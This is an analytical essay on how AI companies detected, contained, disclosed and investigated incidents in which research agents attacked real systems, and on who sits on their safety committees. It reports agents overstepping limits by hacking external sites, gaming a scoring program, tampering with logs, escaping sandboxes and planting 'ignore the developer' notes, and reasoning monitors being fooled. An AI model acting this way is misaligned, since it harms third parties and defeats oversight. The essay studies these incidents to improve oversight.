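Faster detection does not always require ML expertise. A sealed test environment should make no outside connections, so a security engineer can set an alarm for any connection without knowing anything about the model. Anthropic said checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped. A ban on outside connections would have helped less with the Medicare agent, whose research task probably required it to be online, but a security specialist who saw its commands could still have recognised an attack.

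ML expertise matters more when a monitor relies on what the model writes. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught its three main incidents. These monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A security team with only the after-the-run monitors could easily have thought itself well protected against a model that wrote openly about publishing malware.

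Someone also has to choose which runs to monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had left some runs with tools unmonitored. After the Hugging Face attack, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools.

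### Judging how bad it is

The Medicare incident was minor by the usual measures of a data breach. The agent read parts of some internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and not heavily protected. He was worried that the agent had got past the protection without anyone asking it to.

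He was worried about the model, and only ML researchers can establish how widely his concern applies. A model that attacks a website after failing to reach its goal may do the same elsewhere, against sites that hold much more sensitive data. If it did this in one run in a million, two billion runs would include 2,000 attacks. A company therefore needs one severity rating for the damage, which a security team can give within hours, and another for what the incident shows about the model, which may take weeks.

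Nobody can wait that long while a model is still running, so OpenAI's August procedure makes pausing the default. If its monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, keeping the model running requires ML expertise, but a duty officer who doesn't understand the alarm can still make the safe choice and stop it.

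Pausing by default makes sense when a needless pause costs much less than a missed attack. Suppose a pause wastes $1 million of computing time and an attack that continues does $50 million of damage. Pausing is then cheaper on average if more than 2% of alarms are real. An ML researcher who is 95% sure that an alarm is false should still pause, because the 5% chance that it is real is above that threshold.

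### Stopping the model

In the autumn, OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every request fails until the system is working again.

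The 35 seconds cover only the last step. OpenAI's August target allowed 30 minutes to issue an alert after monitoring detected something concerning, and teams then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An attack could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. Mythos 5's malicious package spread to 15 systems in about that time. Control Room can shorten the wait because the monitors may now pause a dangerous job themselves. ML researchers and security staff have to decide in advance what should trigger an automatic pause, since nobody will be there to judge each case.

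Both companies contained their incidents before they understood them. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day.

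The Hugging Face attack suggests that containment can depend on understanding the model. Responders who stopped only the agents they had caught would have left hundreds of others running and a message board with more than 70,000 messages in place. They needed to know that the supposedly isolated agents were working together to recognize that stopping one was not enough.

OpenAI later discovered that misbehaviour could outlast a single run in other ways. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model related to Astra had written instructions into 27 summaries of its own earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. A security specialist would know to look for hidden programs that could restart an attack, but might not think to search the model's summaries. An ML researcher would know that the model reads them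 when it continues a long task.

Giving the model a warning may not work either. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, with stronger signs that its targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In each of these cases, though, a cruder measure would have worked. The company could have stopped every run, disconnected the network and quarantined all the files the agents shared. A company that doesn't understand its model can compensate by switching off more. That is disruptive but possible in a research cluster. If hospitals and banks were relying on the model, ML researchers would have to judge whether removing one tool or one version would be enough.

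Responders also have to save the evidence before anyone wipes the machines, and this matters more now that California has sued OpenAI over the attack. Security staff routinely copy disks and network logs. An ML researcher would add the exact version of the model, its instructions and every result its tools returned, because nobody can rerun the incident without them. Once these items are on the checklist, a security engineer can collect them. Investigators also need records that the agents could not access, because the transcripts may be false. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

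### Telling victims and regulators

OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own security team recorded it. The email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September with the help of penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

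Machine learning had little to do with any of these steps. The email described the flaw and the files the agent had read, and noted no sign that the agent had seen personal information. An ordinary security team could act on that. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved several days.

The government depended on OpenAI for an account of the agent's behaviour. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with the company on 22 September. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

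Anthropic was much faster to notify the affected organisations. It identified three incidents on Friday 24 July, contacted the organisations on Monday and published its report on Thursday. It also explained in the report why the models had acted as they did, but later had to withdraw much of that explanation. A first notice should cover what the intruder reached and how to fix the vulnerability, and leave the explanation of the model's behaviour for later.

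OpenAI set itself disclosure targets in September. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company tracks, investigates and publishes cases of misaligned behaviour. Fried and Sabin reported that any employee may flag a suspected case for safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within 6 business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will often involve outside organisations, take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosure, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

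The shortest targets will therefore mostly cover incidents that stayed inside OpenAI, while one like the Medicare breach would probably go on the slow track. Delaying publication is reasonable because details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the flaw's owner.

The law sets its own deadlines for incident response. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

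| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
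| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods start when the company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved, so a company that searches its transcripts slowly gets a later deadline. A five-day limit on the Medicare breach would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email. It is doubtful whether any of these rules covered a breach in Australia that injured nobody.

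The company itself first decides whether an event is reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how much can depend on that decision. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident because it had harmed a third party. It considered the separate wiki incident more like a research finding, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the EU Code, which sets fixed deadlines.

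A lawyer can apply most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident without technical help, including the parts that cover death or injury from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The lawyer would need help with the part that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

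Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. The agents were taking a hacking test. The lawyer needs an ML researcher's help to judge whether the test was also designed to elicit deception, and whether the behaviour suggests a greater danger elsewhere. If the researcher cannot answer within 15 days, the lawyer can still report the event and describe the uncertainty.

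### Finding out why the model acted

Anthropic's own investigation shows how easily a first diagnosis can go wrong. In July it judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It had misunderstood its testing partner, Irregular, about internet access, and the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

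ML researchers changed the diagnosis by running experiments on the models. They restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, altered what it could see, and checked whether its actions changed. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results, one at a time and without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The information had been clear enough, so the misreading probably came from something in the run itself, such as the model's pursuit of its task. Researchers also examined the model's internal activity, but this gave only weak evidence.

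Reruns also overturned a reassuring result. An internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and in July Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded the less common outcome. A model that stops in one run out of five will produce a reassuring transcript a fifth of the time, and reading that transcript closely can't show how often the model would continue.

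Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented its incident, but they would have been less reliable for Mythos 5, which tended to explain away signs that it was doing real harm. A security report that listed both incidents as "unauthorised access through a misconfigured network" would be correct but would omit this difference.

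The diagnosis of the Hugging Face attack also changed. OpenAI originally said, according to The Decoder, that the agents attacked to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated and found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

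OpenAI could fix the problem by storing the solutions somewhere safer if the agents were trying to get the solutions, but not if they were trying to understand the scoring. In that case, the agents would still look for ways to satisfy a scoring program without doing the task, and OpenAI would also have to examine whether training had rewarded this. Only someone who knows how reinforcement learning works is likely to see why this small difference in motive matters so much for the fix.

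METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment produced the model's motives. It would prefer that independent researchers conduct these investigations or at least review them. Outsiders have less reason than the company to accept a convenient explanation, but they need enough access to test others. According to beSpacific's repost of METR's report (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly examining events between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

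Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both arrangements still depend on the company's consent, whereas air accident investigators in the United States do not need an airline's permission to examine a crash.

### Repairing the set-up and the model

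Many security experts think the ordinary repairs matter most. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argued that the Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure of containment, and that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. The Anthropic incidents support this, since Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if its test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A network engineer can fix that isolation in hours, and another can verify the fix.

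But a company cannot always isolate a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The Medicare agent probably needed access too. Models do much of their useful work online, where the company cannot block access to everything they might harm. It therefore also needs models that behave well when nothing physically stops them from behaving badly.

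To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test environment with a task that the model could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An executive might reasonably conclude that the problem is more than half fixed.

An ML researcher would be more careful with the 30% figure, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The figure could therefore overstate the danger in real use. It could also understate the danger if a model mistakes a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says it is hard to know how concerning the figure is.

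Anthropic also did not find a single root cause. The biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, so the company thinks its training environments did not directly encourage it. More alignment training reduced it on a test that the researchers had kept separate from the training. A network engineer who had stopped a fault without finding its cause would expect it to return, and ML researchers should be at least as cautious about a model.

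### Deciding to resume

A company may restart work before it has a complete explanation, if it can show that the model could do little harm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI examined each type of work separately and restarted it once it met new security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

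Just over a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November, OpenAI described an arrangement in which its strongest models continually attack the research sandbox to find weaknesses.

OpenAI's published evidence for resuming is mostly about containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment with several layers of defence. The models that attacked it found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Security specialists can confirm each flaw and check that the repair works, but finding these flaws doesn't show how many remain.

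Two teams can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds, so its 10 flaws are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams found 14, leaving about one undiscovered. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 40, with 21 undiscovered. An executive could reasonably restart in the first case but not in the second.

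The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. Two copies of the same model tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. An ML researcher can judge how different two models are, and a human team would make the comparison more informative. The teams also have to repeat the search with each stronger model, which may get past barriers that stopped the previous one.

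Relying on containment was reasonable for an offline training run, since the evidence that retraining has fixed a model's behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that containment works. This reasoning no longer applies when employees take the model out of the sandbox and give it access to the internet and the company's source code. The executive who approves that access needs evidence about how the model behaves, and ML researchers have to supply it.

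The timing also made OpenAI's decision hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI called for structured safety documentation on 28 September, three days before the pause ended, while it was still working on a framework for such documentation. It published its detailed account of the new containment on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart. OpenAI could have published beforehand which attacks the containment had to withstand and what result would keep the models switched off.

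## Who sits on the safety committees and how they use experts

Most of the people who can approve a restart or a release rely on reports and briefings instead of running the tests themselves. It therefore matters whether any of them could find a mistake in a report, and whether people who know about a problem can tell them about it.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct role. It elects directors and advises the company's leaders on major decisions, but risk decisions need its approval only in special cases.

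### The members in December 2026

In the table below, someone counts as having ML expertise if their published career history includes training, testing or changing ML models, or leading research that did so. "Related" means they have done software engineering or quantitative research in another field, or led an organisation that does.

| Body | Member | Background | ML expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
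| OpenAI's committee | Zico Kolter (chair) | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| | Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center | Yes |
| | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook | Related |
| | Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | No |
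| | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | No |
| Anthropic's trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, co-founded a firm that evaluates aid programmes | Related |
| | Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security | No |
| | Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Related |
| | Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Related |
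| | Vacant | | |

The rule covers careers only, so it misses whatever a general or a lawyer has learned from two years of briefings.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four of the five committee members. O'Brien still counted four in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (November 2025). The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026. Seligman's entry is based on the 2024 list.

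Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment to the trust in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had filled one of two open seats in October. The other had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar was the trust's only lawyer, and he joined the management that the trust is supposed to check. Whether or not the prospect of a job affected his judgement, a trustee who hopes to work at the company has a reason not to annoy its management.

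The trust has the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). On 7 October it had filled only three of those seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who made their careers in streaming, corporate finance and pharmaceuticals. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investor (*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists all six). The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three. He also has the most ML expertise of the directors, and the board reviews his safety decisions.

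### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the evidence before the board committee does and recommends what to do. OpenAI describes it only as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders and does not name its members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has ever run an evaluation. Under the company's 2023 rules, the chief executive appointed the members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

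OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may" ask independent experts for opinions to assist the group. Consultation is therefore optional, and a group without an experienced tester might not notice that it needs one.

Google DeepMind has named the leaders of its internal councils but not their full membership. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King, have chaired the council that reviews projects for responsibility and safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder and ML researcher, has led another on extreme risks. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's refers to senior decision-makers. Neither company names the people who advise these decision-makers or states what the advisers must know.

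The work of these bodies is mostly not public, even when their members' names are. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The agreement that sets out the powers of Anthropic's trust is also private. Outsiders can see that a qualified person served on one of these bodies, but they usually cannot find out whether she objected to a decision or what happened when she did.

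### Industries that write the requirement down

Four American committees do comparable work under public rules about who may serve.

| Committee | What it does | Who must or should be on it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of a large bank | Oversees how the bank manages risk | At least one person with experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, and an independent chair |
| Data monitoring committee for a drug trial | Looks at results during the trial and recommends whether to stop | Doctors in the relevant specialty and at least one biostatistician |
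| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee on drugs | Advises whether the evidence supports approval | At least two specialists in the disease, people qualified to judge drug evidence, and representatives of consumers and industry |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews applications to build and run nuclear reactors | Up to 15 people, in technical fields that the regulator names when it advertises a seat |

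No equivalent rule applies to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. If Kolter and Christiano both resigned, OpenAI could replace them with two more lawyers without breaking any published expertise requirement.

The drug-trial committee is the closest match to an AI safety committee. Doctors can say whether a side effect is dangerous, but they may not know that checking the results ten times during a trial makes a false alarm much more likely than checking once. A statistician knows this but may not recognise the side effect, so FDA guidance recommends having both on the committee. An AI committee needs a biologist and an ML tester for the same reason.

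In drug trials, a statistician usually prepares the interim results for the monitoring committee without showing them to the company running the trial, so that the company isn't tempted to change it. At OpenAI, the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations, though the committee also meets the safety and security teams. The leaders could accurately report that a model "performed below the threshold" and still leave out information that an independent statistician would have put first.

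A written requirement alone is not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee, yet the bank went about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer and collapsed in March 2023. One qualified member can also do little if nobody prepares the evidence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice to lead OpenAI's committee, but that much depended on whether it could hire staff.

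### Independence and knowledge

OpenAI's committee began with more ML expertise and less independence than it had by September 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced in May that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would help lead the committee, and CIO Dive reported that the company's chief scientist and its heads of alignment science, preparedness and security would also serve. By September, Altman and the four staff members were no longer on the committee. The reorganised committee had one member with ML expertise, Kolter, and he did not work for OpenAI.

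That was probably the right tradeoff, because a head of preparedness who votes on a release has to judge her own team's tests while her employer watches. But the committee still depends on people like her for facts, so it may have to trust management's estimate of the risk even though it can decide independently how much risk is acceptable.

Both qualities matter most when the company would benefit from a particular answer and a layperson could not spot a wrong one. An example is the question of whether testers tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities. The hospital buying a scanner, described earlier, found an outside physicist, but there are few people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies.

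Christiano's seat on OpenAI's committee shows how hard it is to get both expertise and independence. He knows OpenAI's methods well because he used to work there, and he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to do what people want. He also advises the US government on AI standards. To manage the conflict, he has agreed not to work on anything involving OpenAI, or on any model evaluations, in his government job, so the government loses some of his expertise as an evaluator.

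Christiano (2026) openly criticised OpenAI in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the figures as subjective beliefs. Nobody can check such estimates against a record, so other members needn't defer to them. They should take him much more seriously if he says that a training run rewarded the wrong behaviour, because he can point to the evidence.

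Anthropic assigns oversight and technical review to different people. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new trustees themselves, as loops notes. According to Anthropic, they look for expertise "across a wide range of areas" and hold no shares in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is stricter about the outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, who must understand AI well enough to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead.

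This division is sensible because an economist can help choose good directors without knowing what elicitation is. The trustees still need enough interactional expertise to read a critical review and tell whether the company has answered it. If a reviewer wrote that the tests had allowed too few attempts, and the company replied that it had run 10,000 questions, a trustee would have to notice that the number of questions doesn't show whether the tests allowed enough attempts at each one.

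### Assessors inside the company

In 2026, outside reviewers began working inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on the company as well as the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. An outsider with access only to the finished model can't check this.

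Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
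| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

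The programme differs from what Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than assessment.

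Some restrictions are reasonable, since an assessor could leak methods that took years to develop. The assessors have also kept the right to describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it may not publish any results about it. Of the restrictions on Transluce, this one matters most for the Safety and Security Committee, because the committee will receive the complete findings and will be the only body outside management to see evidence about the models the public knows least about. Transluce can also take a complaint directly to the committee. The committee used to depend heavily on management's briefings,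 so this is a real improvement, provided that a member can follow a technical report well enough to ask why a test was missing.

Earlier outside reviewers worked less closely with the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and approved which confidential information it could publish. An embedded assessor can also ask the person who ran a test, in person, what went wrong. Such a conversation would probably have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* about how much of a monitoring system had been attacked by experts.

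### Safety cases as a way to share the work

A committee with mixed expertise also needs evidence in a form that each member can examine. One option is a safety case, in which the writer starts with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies took an interest. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and has begun with less demanding documentation.

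Apollo Research will test four claims at OpenAI that could form part of such a case:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not lead them to do so.
3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

A lawyer who has never trained a model can see that the third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts would be much less reassuring if models could hide their reasoning. She could then ask the ML members how strong the evidence for the fourth claim is, which is a better use of her time than trying to follow every test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessments be organised around a developer's safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or disprove, and borrows from auditing in other industries.

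Safety cases can also make a weak argument look thorough. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave later found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. The people writing the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already believed. An AI company that has already decided to launch a model could easily do the same, so someone else has to try to disprove its safety case.

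### How committees lose what their members know

A committee can have the right experts and still not use what they know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best, given all the information. When every student had all of it, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The four students together still had everything they needed, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

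Discussion didn't fix the problem, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning anything they know, a fact that all four people know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. People also tend to arrive with a preference and talk about whatever supports it.

Suppose four people are deciding whether to release a model. They have all read a summary with three reassuring results, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't:

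- The ML tester knows that the model had only one attempt at each task.
- The biologist knows that the test left out the hardest laboratory step.
- The security specialist knows that some approved customers share their accounts.
- The lawyer knows that the company publicly promised a second round of tests.

Suppose four committee members each see three reasons to release a model and one reason to wait that the others don't see. Each is inclined to release, though together they have four reasons to wait. If each worry has an independent 30% chance of being mentioned, about one will come up on average, and all four will come up less than 1% of the time.

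A 2012 review of 65 such studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information. The students choosing an imaginary president had little at stake, and professionals may try harder. One simple remedy is to tell everyone in advance which member knows most about which subject. When Stasser and his colleagues did this in later experiments, the groups discussed more of the information that only one person had.

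### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

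NASA officials objected strongly, and Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk privately. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including him, then reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers to agree. The launch went ahead, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

Thiokol's engineers had the right expertise and clearly objected to launching Challenger, but the people between them and the NASA officials who made the final decision did not pass the objection on. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that those officials probably would not have launched if they had known.

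The engineers had also presented their evidence badly. They showed NASA only the earlier flights with O-ring damage, and because some of those had taken place in warm weather, temperature seemed to matter little. The pattern is much clearer when the flights without damage are included. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. A statistician might well have asked for the flights they left out.

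OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. They were right but had no measurement to support their concern. An expert with a vague worry needs a colleague who can help turn it into evidence and a committee that gives them time. Thiokol's engineers later complained that NASA had expected them to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. A committee should decide beforehand which side has to prove its case.

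### Who combines the evidence at OpenAI

A dispute in August 2026 was partly about who at OpenAI sees all the evidence together. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly divided this work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, apparently with no job losses, and described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

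OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing hers.

Both sides agree that different people now lead different subjects. Constantin argued that no single team understands all the risks together any more. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does, or at least that she could. Dividing the work has advantages, because a biology leader may know the latest research better than a general risk team would. But some risks involve more than one subject. For example, an attacker could use one model's hacking ability to steal a model that is more dangerous in biology, and neither subject's leader would necessarily account for that risk.

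For OpenAI's committee, it matters more whether Jain, or someone working for her, has the time and authority to combine the three assessments than whether the company still has a team called "preparedness". The governance framework of May 2026 listed a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who could propose changes to it, but OpenAI's August statement did not mention that post.

### The three dismissed researchers

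OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

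Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he had tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that senior leaders knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

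Wang's case was different. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. She said the IT department had failed to remove the access when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press. They said they had heard rumours about a shared board memo that nobody had ever raised with them.

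Outsiders cannot check these accounts against the investigation's evidence. Both could be partly true, since the rules may have been as unclear as Korbak and colleagues say and one or more of the three may still have broken them. OpenAI has good reason to protect secrets that a competitor or a hostile government could use.

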